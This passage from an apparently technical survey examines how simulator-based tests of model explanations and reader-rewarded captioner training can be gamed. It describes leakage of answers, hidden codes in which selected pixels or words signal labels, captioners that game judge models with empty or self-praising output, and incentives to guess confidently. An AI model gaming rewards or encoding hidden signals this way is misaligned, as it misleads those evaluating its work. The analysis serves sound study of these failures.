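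LAS limits the reward for leakage but doesn't remove it. If the explanations in the invented case had read "the answer is B" for the 80 leaking items and had made no difference to the other 20, LAS would be (30 + 0)/2, or 15 points. That is higher than before, even though the leaking explanations would contain only the answer. A tester should therefore report the two group averages as well as the total. The equal weighting also makes the score unstable when one group is small. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score.

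LAS also depends on the simulator and the random seed. One model's explanations scored −15.8, −5.6 and −4.7 on SNLI in three training runs with different seeds. Human explanations scored 4.3 on SNLI with T5-Base as the simulator and −1.1 with RoBERTa-Large. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 items, they found 428 leaking explanations, 87 of which (about one in five) the simulator had missed.

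Human ratings of the explanations would not have solved the problem, because crowdworkers' ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone.

Hase and colleagues also tried to train leakage out. They rewarded an explainer when the simulator succeeded with the input and explanation together, and penalised it when the explanation alone was enough. With p for the probability that the simulator gives to the model's output, and α for the balance between the two terms, the reward was

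$$\alpha\, p(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) - (1-\alpha)\, p(\hat y \mid \hat e)$$

For one model, leakage on the commonsense questions fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. But with the more stable of the two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

### A choice of words can encode the answer

Letting explanations contain only words from the input, as Sun and colleagues did for their trained simulators, might help prevent leakage. The explainer then can't write "the answer is B", though it can still encode a message in its choice of words.

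*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple code of this kind. A program explains the labels of film reviews by highlighting one token in each review, a full stop for a positive label and a comma for a negative one. The highlighted token is always in the review, and a reader that learns the rule will always get the label right, even though the punctuation is not a reason for liking or disliking the film.

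Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition. Let v be the positions that the explanation selects, a the words at those positions, y the label, and Eᵥ an indicator that is 1 when the method selects exactly v. The explanation encodes the label if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

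The method's selection of these words gives information about the label that the words themselves do not. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and commas are equally common in positive and negative reviews. The probability of a positive label is still 50% after we learn that a review has a comma in a certain place, but it drops to zero once we learn that the method selected that comma.

Such codes can arise in training without anyone designing them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that trains two models together on images of handwritten digits. The first model selects a single pixel, and the second has to name the digit from it. The pair reached 96.0% accuracy, even though one pixel can't show the shape of a digit. The first model recognised the digit and signalled it by the position of the pixel it selected. Each image has 784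 pixels, more than enough to assign a different one to each digit.

To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with randomly chosen pixels visible. Because the choice was random, it gave no information about the digit, and EVAL-X had to learn from the pixels' values. Its accuracy on the coded selections was 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. It reached 86.7% on selections from a method designed to avoid such codes, which highlighted larger parts of each digit. The evaluator must not be trained on the selections being tested, because a model retrained on them can learn the code and give it a high score, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out.

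Pressure for short explanations makes the problem worse. Jethani and colleagues study a jointly trained pair when training penalises longer selections. They prove that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the pair's best strategy is to select at most one feature.

Language models can also leave out what determined their selection. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 invented reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. Some ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", and others with a sentence that changed nothing. Llama had to judge the film and select all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Someone reading only the selected words would get the right sentiment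 but would not learn how the model had reached it. This meets the same definition as the pixel example, because the selection depends on decisive words that the explanation omits, although it needn't be a learned code.

An independent evaluator doesn't catch every code. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", an explainer could use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then highlight "terrible". The evaluator has learned that "terrible" usually means a bad review, so it predicts the right label from a word about the reviewer's day. Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that achieve optimal scores under EVAL-X's metrics, which include accuracy. But Puli and colleagues prove that no explanation that encodes can achieve the best possible score under a version that scores the probability of the label. Even so, if explanations may contain only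 a few words, one that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't.

Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for encoding. They estimate it as the information that the choice of inputs adds about the label beyond what the values of those inputs provide. Their score, STRIPE-X, ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it if the penalty is large enough and the estimates are accurate. The score works only for explanations that select parts of the input. Free-text explanations can also encode an answer, but Puli and colleagues leave them to future work.

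### Why hiding the class names does not cure leakage

ConSim tried to prevent simulators from doing the task themselves by including a version with anonymous class labels. Without examples or explanations showing which label means "surgeon", a simulator should score no better than chance.

Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation they call classes-as-concepts, in which each class has one concept, its own name. With the class names visible, it explains the output "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon", which is useless. Its average score was 0.002 above the baseline without explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

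When the class names are hidden, the same explanation links "Class_0" to "surgeon", which reveals what the label means. The simulator can then classify the biographies itself again. Classes-as-concepts scored highest in the comparison, 0.138 above the baseline and 0.022 above the next-best method, the sparse autoencoder, even though its explanations contain no information about how the classifier decides.

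Removing the class names from the explanations as well would not be enough, because synonyms and related words can also reveal the class. "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the dentist class almost as clearly as "dentist" does, while a concept about professors and faculty does not. A method can therefore rank highly in the anonymous test partly because its concepts make the classes easy to recognise. But a classifier may use words about teeth to recognise dentists, and then those words are both a leak and a correct explanation. The score alone can't show which of these helped the simulator.

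### Controls, and what they leave undetected

No single control covers both shortcuts. Most of the controls in the table are easy to run, since they repeat the same test with something removed or replaced.

| Control | What it reveals or prevents | What it leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Run the simulator with only the task description and class names | How much it predicts by doing the task itself | Whether it would use a better explanation |
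| Include many of the explained model's errors | High scores from always giving the correct answer | Errors that the simulator shares with the model |
| Use difficult questions, or questions with no correct answer | Success from general knowledge of the task | Judgements that the simulator and the model have in common |
| Explain only the learning examples | Direct copying of an output from its explanation | Explanations that reveal what hidden class labels mean |
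| Predict the output from the explanation alone, and report both LAS groups | Gains that come mainly from leaking items | Leaks that the simulator misses, and whether a leak is also good evidence |
| Add an empty explanation that names the classes | How high leakage alone can score | How much of another method's score comes from leakage |
| Test selected words on an evaluator trained on random selections | Many codes based on which words the explainer selects | Misleading words that point to the right label, and codes in free text |

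A simulator can also predict well by copying the model's answers to similar examples. Mills and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with simple rules, one of which gave each test question the answer to its nearest training question. They also chose question templates on which a simple statistical model predicted poorly. These steps make copying less useful, but a simulator that beats the simple rules still may not have used the explanation.

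Poché and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for several simulators, with enough random draws to measure small effects, and giving the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance. Using several simulators guards against the peculiarities of one, such as Llama's losses, but less against habits they share. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 made the same prediction about 85% of the time, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be.

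If an explanation doesn't improve the simulator's predictions, the tester still doesn't know whether the simulator ignored it. Poché and colleagues state that their results do not establish that explanations go unused. A simulator may use an explanation and still give the answer it would have given without it, and helpful and harmful changes to its answers can cancel out in the average. Their simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and worked on tasks they had probably seen in training. A larger model on an unfamiliar task might use explanations more.

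## Training a captioner on its reader's accuracy

A shortcut in a prediction test distorts the score but doesn't change the explanation. If the score becomes a reward, training changes the explanation in whatever way raises the score. Several groups now train image captioners using the reader's accuracy as the reward. Captions suit this method because a program can mark answers to questions about an image, and a person can still check the caption against the image.

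### How CapRL scores a caption

Xing and colleagues designed CapRL to replace two common ways of training captioners. One is imitation of reference captions, which needs expensive data and teaches the model a single description per image when many would be correct. The other is a judge model that rates captions, which has biases that the captioner can exploit. CapRL trains Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, in repeated steps:

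1. The captioner gets an image and a general instruction to describe it, and samples a group of captions. It doesn't see any questions.
2. For each caption, a program draws several multiple-choice questions about the image and shuffles the options each time.
3. The reader, a text-only model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers each question from the caption alone.
4. The caption's reward is the share of correct answers.
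5. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty updates the captioner.

Shuffling the options matters because language models tend to favour certain positions. Repeated draws average out this bias and some of the luck in any single answer. In a smaller experiment on five benchmarks, the average score rose from 47.3 with one draw per caption to 48.4 with four, and eight draws gave no further gain.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose there are three questions about the invented photograph of the girl, the tree and the kite: what colour the kite is, what colour the coat is and where the kite is. Four draws give the question about the kite's colour twice and each of the others once.

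| Caption | Kite's colour | Coat's colour | Kite's position | Kite's colour again | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A girl in a green coat stands under a bare tree." | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.25 |
| "A girl in a green coat stands under a bare tree with a red kite in its branches." | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 |

If these two captions were the whole group, the mean reward would be 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.375. The update uses each caption's distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is −1 for the first caption and +1 for the second. None of the questions is about a dog, so adding "A dog sleeps beside her" to the second caption would leave its reward at 1 unless the extra sentence confused the reader.

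The first caption gets no credit for lucky guesses because the reader's instructions include the option "cannot answer based on the caption" and tell the reader to ignore outside knowledge. In one worked example, a caption mentions a British flag without describing it, and the reader should decline to name the flag's colours. This only works if the 3-billion-parameter reader follows the instructions.

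### Where the questions come from

A question such as "What colour is the fire engine?" would reward almost any caption, because the reader can guess the answer without one. Xing and colleagues therefore filter the questions before training. Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes five questions with answers for each image. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B then attempts each question several times with the image and several times without it. A question stays in the training set only if the smaller model usually succeeds with the image and usually fails without it. Training on 20,000 examples that the filter had rejected gave an average score 1.1 points lower than training on 20,000 that had passed. The filter is strict, and many rejected questions were only slightly guessable without the image, so this difference may understate the harm from questions that are easy to guess.

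The filter removes questions that the small model cannot answer from the image, so captions get no reward for details that only a better model would notice. It also checks one Qwen model's answers with another Qwen model. If both misread a chart in the same way, the wrong reading becomes the "correct" answer, and a caption has to repeat the mistake to get the reward.

The training needs only a few questions per image. After training on 20,000 images, the average score on the same five benchmarks was 48.0 with one question per image and 48.5 with two or three, up from 40.6 before training. One likely reason is that the captioner can't tell which detail a question will be about, so it has to describe many.

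### Results, and the two judge models

Xing and colleagues tested captioners much as the reward does. A text-only model answered questions from 11 benchmarks using only the captions. The table gives the average score and the scores on two of the benchmarks, InfoVQA (infographics) and MathVision (competition mathematics).

| Captioner | Average | InfoVQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 39.9 | 40.2 | 22.6 |
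| The same model trained on ratings from UnifiedReward | 38.4 | 33.6 | 24.5 |
| The same model trained on ratings from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 | 49.3 | 24.1 |
| The same model trained with CapRL | 48.3 | 64.8 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without this training | 48.3 | 60.8 | 24.5 |

CapRL raised the small captioner's average score to that of a model 24 times its size. The gains were largest where the answer is a number or label that the captioner can copy from the image. The score on MathVision hardly changed, perhaps because the reader is too weak at mathematics for a better caption to help.

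The two judge models saw both the image and the caption and rated the caption from 1 to 5, so they could in principle have marked down a false statement, which a text-only reader can't do. In practice, the captioner learned to write what each judge rated highly. UnifiedReward, a model built to score images and captions, had been trained on many short captions and rated them higher. The captioner trained on its ratings wrote shorter and shorter captions until it produced only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B rated long captions higher. A captioner trained on its ratings described a survey chart, added a list of "possible implications", and then praised its own description for several paragraphs, including the claim that it "serves as an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image".

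The experiment by Xing and colleagues shows that letting a judge see the image doesn't ensure that its score depends on the image. They conclude that judge rewards are fundamentally unreliable for captions, but testing two small judges with one short prompt is not enough to support that. A stronger judge that had to check each statement separately might resist both tricks. Self-praise in a caption doesn't help a reader name the tallest bar in a chart, so it doesn't increase a reward based on the reader's accuracy.

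The comparison with the 72-billion-parameter model needs more caution, because the reader in the test was a fine-tuned version of the reader used in training. CapRL's captioner, unlike the larger one, had adapted to this reader over thousands of captions. The equal averages therefore mean that the two sets of captions are equally useful to this reader, but another reader might rank them differently.

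Using the captions as training data gives better evidence that the gains carry over. Xing and colleagues had the trained captioner describe 5 million images, then trained new vision-language models on the image-caption pairs. With 1 million of the captions, a model built from Qwen parts averaged 59.7 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for the best existing caption set of the same size. With a different image encoder and language model (InternLM2.5-7B), the averages were 59.6 and 57.4. The advantage also held when the images were the same and only the captions differed.

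These models learned from images and captions together, then had to answer questions in ordinary English. If the captions had often used "dog" to signal red, the models would have learned the wrong meaning of "dog" and probably scored lower. The results are evidence against a widespread private code. They are weaker evidence about occasional false details, which might not lower the scores of a model trained on a million captions. They also don't isolate the effect of the reward, since the comparison doesn't include captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B before its CapRL training.

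### PRCO: writing the caption for a known question

While CapRL's captions are meant to serve any question, *Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe only what a particular question requires. Its method, PRCO, uses one vision-language model in two roles, with a different prompt for each. As captioner, the model sees the image and the question and writes down the relevant evidence. As reader, it answers the question from the caption and, for most of the training, the image too. Both roles share the same parameters, so every update can affect both.

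For each question, the model writes four captions and then eight answers to each caption. With z for the caption, q for the question, L for the verdict of a leakage checker (1 for a leak, 0 otherwise) and âg for the g-th answer, a caption's reward is

$$R(z) = \big(1 - L(q,z)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{g=1}^{8}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_g = a^{*}\big]$$

Suppose the four captions lead to 2, 4, 6 and 8 correct answers, and the checker flags the last one as a leak. The rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, with a mean of 0.375. Training then makes the second and third captions more likely and the other two less likely. Without the checker, the last caption would have received a reward of 1, and training would have reinforced it the most.

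The answers earn a separate reward, 90% for being correct and 10% for following the required format. The rewards are separate so that training can distinguish errors of perception from errors of reasoning. In ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers, a model receives a zero whether it misreads a diagram or reasons badly. Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify the wrong answers on WeMath, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems. Ordinary training reduced perception errors by 7.6%, and PRCO reduced them by 39.2%.

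For the first 40 of 200 training steps, the reader gets no image. Miao and colleagues found that a reader with early access to the image ignores the caption and solves the problem from the image. Good and bad captions then lead to similar numbers of correct answers, so their rewards hardly differ and the captioner has little to learn from. After this warm-up, the reader gets the image as well as the caption, because some layouts and geometric relations are hard to put into words.

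Miao and colleagues train PRCO without a KL penalty, following an existing recipe that omits it to encourage exploration. The reader also adapts while the captioner trains. Under the same conditions, the messages of Lazaridou and colleagues decayed into "it is camping camping". PRCO's published captions are ordinary English, and 200 steps may be too few for much drift. But four selected examples can't rule out a private code between captioner and reader, and Miao and colleagues don't report a comparison run with the penalty.

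### Does the leakage checker work?

The checker is another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. It receives the question and the caption but not the image or the correct answer, so it must use the wording alone to classify whether the caption states an answer.

This is easier for questions that need reasoning. In one published example, the question is which model in a table has the highest score in the "Rec" column. The caption lists each model's score in that column, and the reader has to compare them. But for "What colour is the kite?", the word "red" is both the evidence and the answer, so a checker that rejected it would rule out the only useful caption. Hase and colleagues had the same difficulty with their leakage indicator.

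A captioner could also leak the answer through what it chooses to include, as the explainers that highlighted a single pixel did. If the caption for the table gave only the winning model and its score, the reader could infer the answer from the choice of row, and a checker that looks for stated answers could easily miss this.

Miao and colleagues don't report how often the checker misses leaks or rejects sound captions. The prompt in their appendix has a placeholder where the rules for judging leakage should be. The evidence for the checker is indirect. Without it, the trained model's average falls from 49.63 to 48.68, but most of that fall comes from one benchmark, WeMath, where the score drops from 50.29 to 44.19. The average over the other seven benchmarks falls by only 0.2 points, and the model does better without the checker on two of them. The checker may well help, but this result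 is weak evidence that it does.

The appendix reports a test of the reward as a whole. Given the image and the question, GPT-5.5 rated how informative four captions were for each of 200 training questions. The rewards partly matched these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.51 and agreement on the better caption in 73.5% of pairs. Miao and colleagues caution that the reward doesn't verify each visual statement. Useful evidence can receive a low reward if the reader can't use it, and an incomplete caption can receive a high one if the reader finds the missing detail in the image.

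### What each part of PRCO adds

Miao and colleagues trained variants of the 7-billion-parameter model with one part removed or changed.

| Variant | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 49.63 |
| No leakage checker | 48.68 |
| A fixed reader scores the captions | 48.22 |
| Training on answers only, not on captions | 48.19 |
| Reader never sees the image | 47.74 |
| No warm-up | 47.16 |
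| Training on captions only, not on answers | 44.52 |
| Before training | 42.45 |

Most of the improvement comes from training the reader. Training on answers alone gives 5.74 of the 7.18 points, and caption training adds the other 1.44. When a fixed copy of the starting model scored the captions, the result was almost the same as with no caption training. Miao and colleagues argue that the details useful to a reader change as it improves, so a fixed reader comes to reward the wrong ones.

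Each variant's score comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point could partly be chance. The scores also measure the captions only indirectly, because they are based on the final answers of a reader model that can usually see the image. If the reader learned to ignore misleading captions, the average would rise too.

### Related methods

Three more papers reward captions in similar ways. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a captioner to write for a separate text-only model that is good at mathematics. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has one model describe an image and answer a question about it, then answer again using only its description. *Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives a caption a reward of 1 if a separate language model answers correctly from it,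 and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Captioner sees the question? | Reader during training | Reader sees the image? | Protection against leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapRL, by Xing and colleagues | No | Fixed | No | Captioner doesn't know the question |
| PRCO, by Miao and colleagues | Yes | The same model, still learning | After 40 steps | A checker can set the reward to 0 |
| Gou and colleagues | Yes | Fixed | No | Small penalty if the output contains no caption |
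| Li and colleagues | Yes | The same model, still learning | No | None in the reward |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | A separate language model | No | None in the reward |

Two of these groups infer too much from a correct answer. Li and colleagues call a description faithful if the model answers correctly from it, and Pan and colleagues take a correct answer to mean that the caption is accurate. A caption that said only "The answer is B" would pass both tests without describing anything.

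Li and colleagues also measured how often the model answered correctly even though its description didn't give Gemini 2.5 Flash enough information to do so. They report that the extra reward reduced this rate from 10.1% to 9.8% for their 7-billion-parameter model. The unweighted mean of their seven benchmark figures is about 8.7% both with and without the reward. The reported averages may be weighted, but the effect is small either way. The same model's accuracy rose from 50.7 with an answer reward alone to 52.2 with the extra reward added.

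*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a different approach, which removes the pressure on the caption. A large model writes the captions in advance, and training then pushes a second model to respond similarly whether it gets the image or the caption. Because the captions don't change, they can't adapt to a reader, but any errors in them remain.

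### Known or unknown question

A captioner that is given the question can leave out irrelevant details, so its captions are shorter and a person has fewer claims to check. It also seems to learn more from hard problems. Before training, Gou and colleagues got better results from general captions than from captions written for the question. After training, the question-specific captions did better, averaging 53.2 against 51.1. The rewards for general captions had fluctuated without rising steadily, perhaps because a captioner can't predict which detail of a geometry diagram will matter. CapRL's questions are mostly about directly visible details, which may explain why general captions worked there.

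When Gou and colleagues rewarded a captioner for its reader's accuracy, it stopped describing images and began solving the problems, because a solution also helps the reader. They responded to this leakage by subtracting 0.1 from the reward when an output led to a correct answer but contained no caption. After this change, more than 95% of outputs contained a caption during the first 150 steps, and the average rose from 52.2 to 53.2.

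Whether such a small penalty works depends on the other outputs in the group because, as in CapRL, the update divides each reward's distance from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. If four outputs all lead to correct answers and one contains no caption, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the output without a caption gets −1.7. If the output without a caption is the only one that leads to a correct answer, the rewards are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and it gets +1.7. Training therefore still encourages the captioner to solve the hardest questions instead of writing captions. The penalty also doesn't apply to outputs that contain both a caption and the solution. PRCO's checker is meant to catch those outputs.

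Hiding the question from the captioner avoids most of this and makes the captions reusable. Xing and colleagues could not have built a general training set of 5 million images from captions that each answered one question. This is a strong reason to hide the question when people will later check the text or use it for other purposes.

### Fixed or trained reader

PRCO gained 1.41 points by training the reader instead of keeping it fixed, but Lazaridou and colleagues measured drift when two models learned together. Using one model for both roles avoids the need for a second model. Li and colleagues report that 20 training steps took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 without the second round of answers. However, a reader with the captioner's own parameters is the least independent reader possible, because it will tend to share the captioner's mistakes.

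A fixed reader also has to suit the task. Gou and colleagues compared three readers by training a separate captioner with rewards from each. They then tested every captioner with the strongest reader, Qwen3-8B.

| Reader that gave the reward | Average | Effect on the captions |
|---|---|---|
| None (no caption training) | 50.5 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the weakest | 51.9 | Too long, with some inaccurate solutions |
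| R1-Distilled-7B | 53.2 | In between |
| Qwen3-8B, the strongest | 51.3 | Short, with missing details |

Training with the strongest reader produced the worst captioner, even though the same reader was used in the test. Gou and colleagues suggest that the strongest reader could succeed with sparse captions and so rewarded them, while the weakest reader needed captions that also included part of the solution. The differences are small, and they are less certain because the researchers chose each captioner's best checkpoint by its scores on the test benchmarks. Still, a reader that can fill gaps by itself puts less pressure on the captioner to be complete.

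### Access to the image

The caption affects the reward only to the extent that the reader relies on it. PRCO's warm-up shows this, and so do Gou and colleagues, even though their reader never sees the image. When they gave the reader the captioner's tentative solution along with the caption during training, the average fell to 49.5, below the 50.5 without caption training. The reader relied on the solution, so the reward no longer depended much on the caption.

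The better arrangement depends on the system's purpose. If only the final answer matters, the reader should get the image back eventually, since PRCO lost 1.89 points when the reader never did. If the caption is the product, or if people will treat it as the evidence for the answer, the reader should work from the caption alone. A reader with both sources can answer correctly from the image even when the caption is poor, so the captioner isn't penalized.

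### One reader or several

None of these five methods trains its captioner against several readers at once. Gou and colleagues test whether their captioner depends on one reader by replacing that reader after training. The captioner was trained with R1-Distilled-7B as its reader, and its advantage over the captioner without caption training persisted or grew with stronger readers. The captions must therefore contain information that other models can use, at least for mathematics and science problems.

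Replacing the reader after training can reveal a private code, but training against several readers might prevent one, as it did in the earlier experiments with overconfident listeners. A code that only one reader understands would earn only part of the reward. The main objection is the extra computation. PRCO already generates 32 answers for every question, and using three readers would raise that to 96. The readers would also have to differ substantially, since models from the same family may share the habits that a captioner learns to exploit.

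## Whether captions trained for a reader stay true

Testing a caption on a second reader can expose wording that only the first reader understood, but not a plain false statement. If a caption calls a blue kite red, no reader that has only the caption can detect the error. A reader reward penalises this mistake when a question asks about the kite's colour. But it still favours guessing when the captioner is unsure of a detail, and it doesn't penalise false claims that no question covers.

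### Guessing pays better than hedging

Suppose the invented photograph is too dark to show the kite's colour clearly. The captioner assigns a 60% probability to red and 40% to blue, and the answer choices are blue, red, yellow and white.

| What the caption says | What the reader does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The kite is red | Picks red | 0.6 |
| The kite is red or blue | Guesses between the two | 0.5 |
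| The kite's colour is unclear | Guesses among all four | 0.25 |

The definite claim earns the most, although it will be false in 40% of such photographs. It earns the most at any credence above 50%, because "red or blue" always earns 0.5. "Probably red" does better than the other hedges. It earns 0.6 if the reader always picks the more likely colour, but that only equals the reward for the overconfident caption, and it earns less if the reader sometimes picks blue.

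CapRL's reader may decline to answer, but the reward scores a declined answer the same as a wrong one. "The kite's colour is unclear" would then score 0 instead of 0.25. Admitting uncertainty can score higher than guessing only if a wrong answer scores lower than a declined one. If a wrong answer scored −k and a declined one scored 0, "red" would score 0.6 − 0.4k on average, which is below 0 only when k is above 1.5.

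### Claims that no question covers

In the earlier example, the sleeping dog did not lower the caption's reward because no question was about a dog. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this in *VCap* as a general weakness of question-based rewards. A model that writes questions tends to choose prominent things that are easy to ask about, so false claims about small details or relations between objects go unpenalised.

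This explains why training would fail to remove false details, but not why it would add them. The reason may be that CapRL's captioner doesn't know the questions in advance. Let a be the chance that a question asks about some detail, p the chance that the captioner has it right, and b the reader's chance of answering correctly if the caption leaves it out. Stating the detail changes the expected reward by

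$$a\,(p - b)$$

Suppose one question in 50 is about the colour of an umbrella in the background, the captioner names the right colour 30% of the time, and the reader declines to answer when the caption doesn't mention it. Stating a colour then adds 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 to the expected reward, even though the claim is false 70% of the time. A false detail can also lower the reward by confusing the reader about something else, which limits the incentive to state a colour.

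### Hallucination in CapRL's captions

In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared CapRL's captioner with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model it started from. They split each caption into small claims and had vision-language models check whether the image supported each one. CapRL's captioner averaged 66.91 for correctness over nine datasets, slightly below the original model's 67.77. In a separate test on nine partly different datasets, a reader was more accurate with CapRL's captions (51.07) than with the original model's (45.77).

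The correctness of the captions fell on seven datasets, by as much as 3.16 points on MME, a general test of perception, but rose on two, including by 2.13 points on ChartQA, which tests the reading of charts. Captions could become more useful to the reader and less correct on the same dataset. On OCRBench, which tests the reading of printed text, the reader's accuracy rose by 6.15 points while correctness fell by 1.90.

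Tang and colleagues call the increase in hallucination significant, but they report no statistical test, error bars or repeated training runs. If each dataset were equally likely to go up or down, at least seven of the nine would move in the same direction about 18% of the time. The judge's errors add to the uncertainty. On AI2D, a set of textbook diagrams, all seven captioners scored between 48 and 53, including those with more than 30 billion parameters. Either they all describe diagrams badly or the judge rejects many true claims.

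However, an average score can understate the problem for someone who has to check the captions. If the score is the share of supported claims, a caption with 20 claims at 67.77% contains about six unsupported ones, and a caption with 40 claims at 66.91% contains about 13. Tang and colleagues also plot a training run that fits the two arguments above, in which correctness dropped markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising.

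Comparing whole captions would not have revealed the fall. When Qwen3-VL-32B judged each model's captions against those of three other models, CapRL's captioner scored higher than the original model (17.56 versus −6.89, on a scale from −100 to 100).

### Rewards that favour saying less

A judge that sees the image can penalise false claims directly, but the captioner may then leave things out. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports this for holistic rewards, in which the judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave each whole caption one score from 0 to 10. Its instructions mentioned coverage as well as accuracy, but told it to penalise hallucination more than omission.

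Training with these scores quickly reduced false claims but increased the number of missing facts. The captions became much shorter while the reward rose. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference caption. On CAPability, a benchmark of detailed captioning, the score for the number of objects fell from 44.1 before training to 37.0 after training with a reference and 31.1 after training without one.

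A false claim is there in the text for the judge to check, while an omission counts only if the judge thinks of the missing fact. Two definitions from Tang and colleagues show the trade-off. With B_x for the set of facts in the image and B_y for the set of claims in the caption,

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_y|}$$

A caption can be perfectly correct by stating one true fact and nothing else, and perfectly complete by stating every fact in the image along with a hundred falsehoods.

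### Separate rewards for completeness and correctness

Tang and colleagues train a captioner on both quantities. The completeness reward works like CapRL's, but four vision-language models write the questions, about ten per image after filtering, which leaves fewer details uncovered than questions from one model. For the correctness reward, the method splits the caption into at most five claims and a judge checks each against the image. The total is

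$$R = \alpha R_{\text{comp}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{corr}}$$

They set α to 0.05, giving correctness 95% of the weight, on the grounds that hallucinations are sparse. Two captions of the invented photograph show how much this choice matters. Suppose there are three questions, about the coat's colour, the kite's colour and the kite's position. The second caption makes four claims, one of them false.

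| Caption | Completeness | Correctness | Reward at α = 0.05 | Reward at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A girl in a green coat stands under a bare tree." | 1/3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| "A girl in a green coat stands under a bare tree with a red kite in its branches. A dog sleeps beside her." | 1 | 3/4 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

No setting is right for every purpose. At 0.05, the short, true caption scores higher than the fuller caption with the invented dog, but at 0.5 the fuller one scores higher.

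Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both together. The table shows the reader's accuracy and the captions' correctness on two datasets.

| Training | ChartQA, reader | ChartQA, correctness | OCRBench, reader | OCRBench, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
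| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

Training on correctness alone lowered the reader's accuracy on OCRBench by almost ten points, another case of the omission problem. Training on completeness alone, which is close to what CapRL does, raised correctness on one dataset and lowered it slightly on the other. It should also have raised the reader's accuracy on OCRBench but lowered it, so chance differences between training runs may be large. With both rewards, correctness across all nine datasets rose by only 0.38 points, and nearly two-thirds of that came from ChartQA.

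The correctness judge is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model the captioner started from, so it will tend to accept the captioner's own mistakes. The limit of five claims can also let false details through, because a model that picks the most important claims would leave minor ones unchecked. If the five were a random sample, false claims would still lower the reward on average.

### Comparing captions claim by claim

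*ClaimDiff-RL* replaces the judge's single score with a list of errors:

1. Gemini 3 Pro Preview writes a reference caption for the image.
2. The same model, now as judge, lists the differences between the reference and the new caption.
3. For each difference, it looks at the image and decides whether one caption is right, both are or neither is.
4. It gives each error a severity, usually 3 for a false claim, 2 for an omission and 1 for a matter of style.
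5. A formula turns the errors into a reward.

With D for the number of differences, E for the summed weights of the new caption's errors and W for the largest possible weight, one version of the reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{E}{W D}$$

The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6 for severities 1, 2 and 3. If the judge finds four differences, and the new caption has one false claim and one omission, E is 2.85 and the reward is 1 − 2.85/6.4, or about 0.55. Another version, which subtracts the reference's errors from the new caption's, produced fuller captions. When the judge finds no differences, the reward is neutral, so a caption can't earn the maximum reward by including too little to compare.

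The weights control the trade-off. The table gives the average number of errors per caption on 160 test images for the version that accounts for errors in the reference.

| Weights for severities 1, 2 and 3 | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The captioner still has a reason to guess under these weights. Suppose the reference gives the kite's colour and the captioner is 60% confident that it is red. With the default weights, writing "red" carries an average penalty of 0.4 × 1.6, or 0.64, while leaving the colour out carries a penalty of 1.25. Guessing has the lower average penalty whenever the captioner's confidence is above about 22%. Writing "red or blue" may do worst of all, because the judge must treat a hedge as an error if the image is clear. The image may be clear to the judge but not to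 a weaker captioner, which can then be penalised for admitting that it is unsure.

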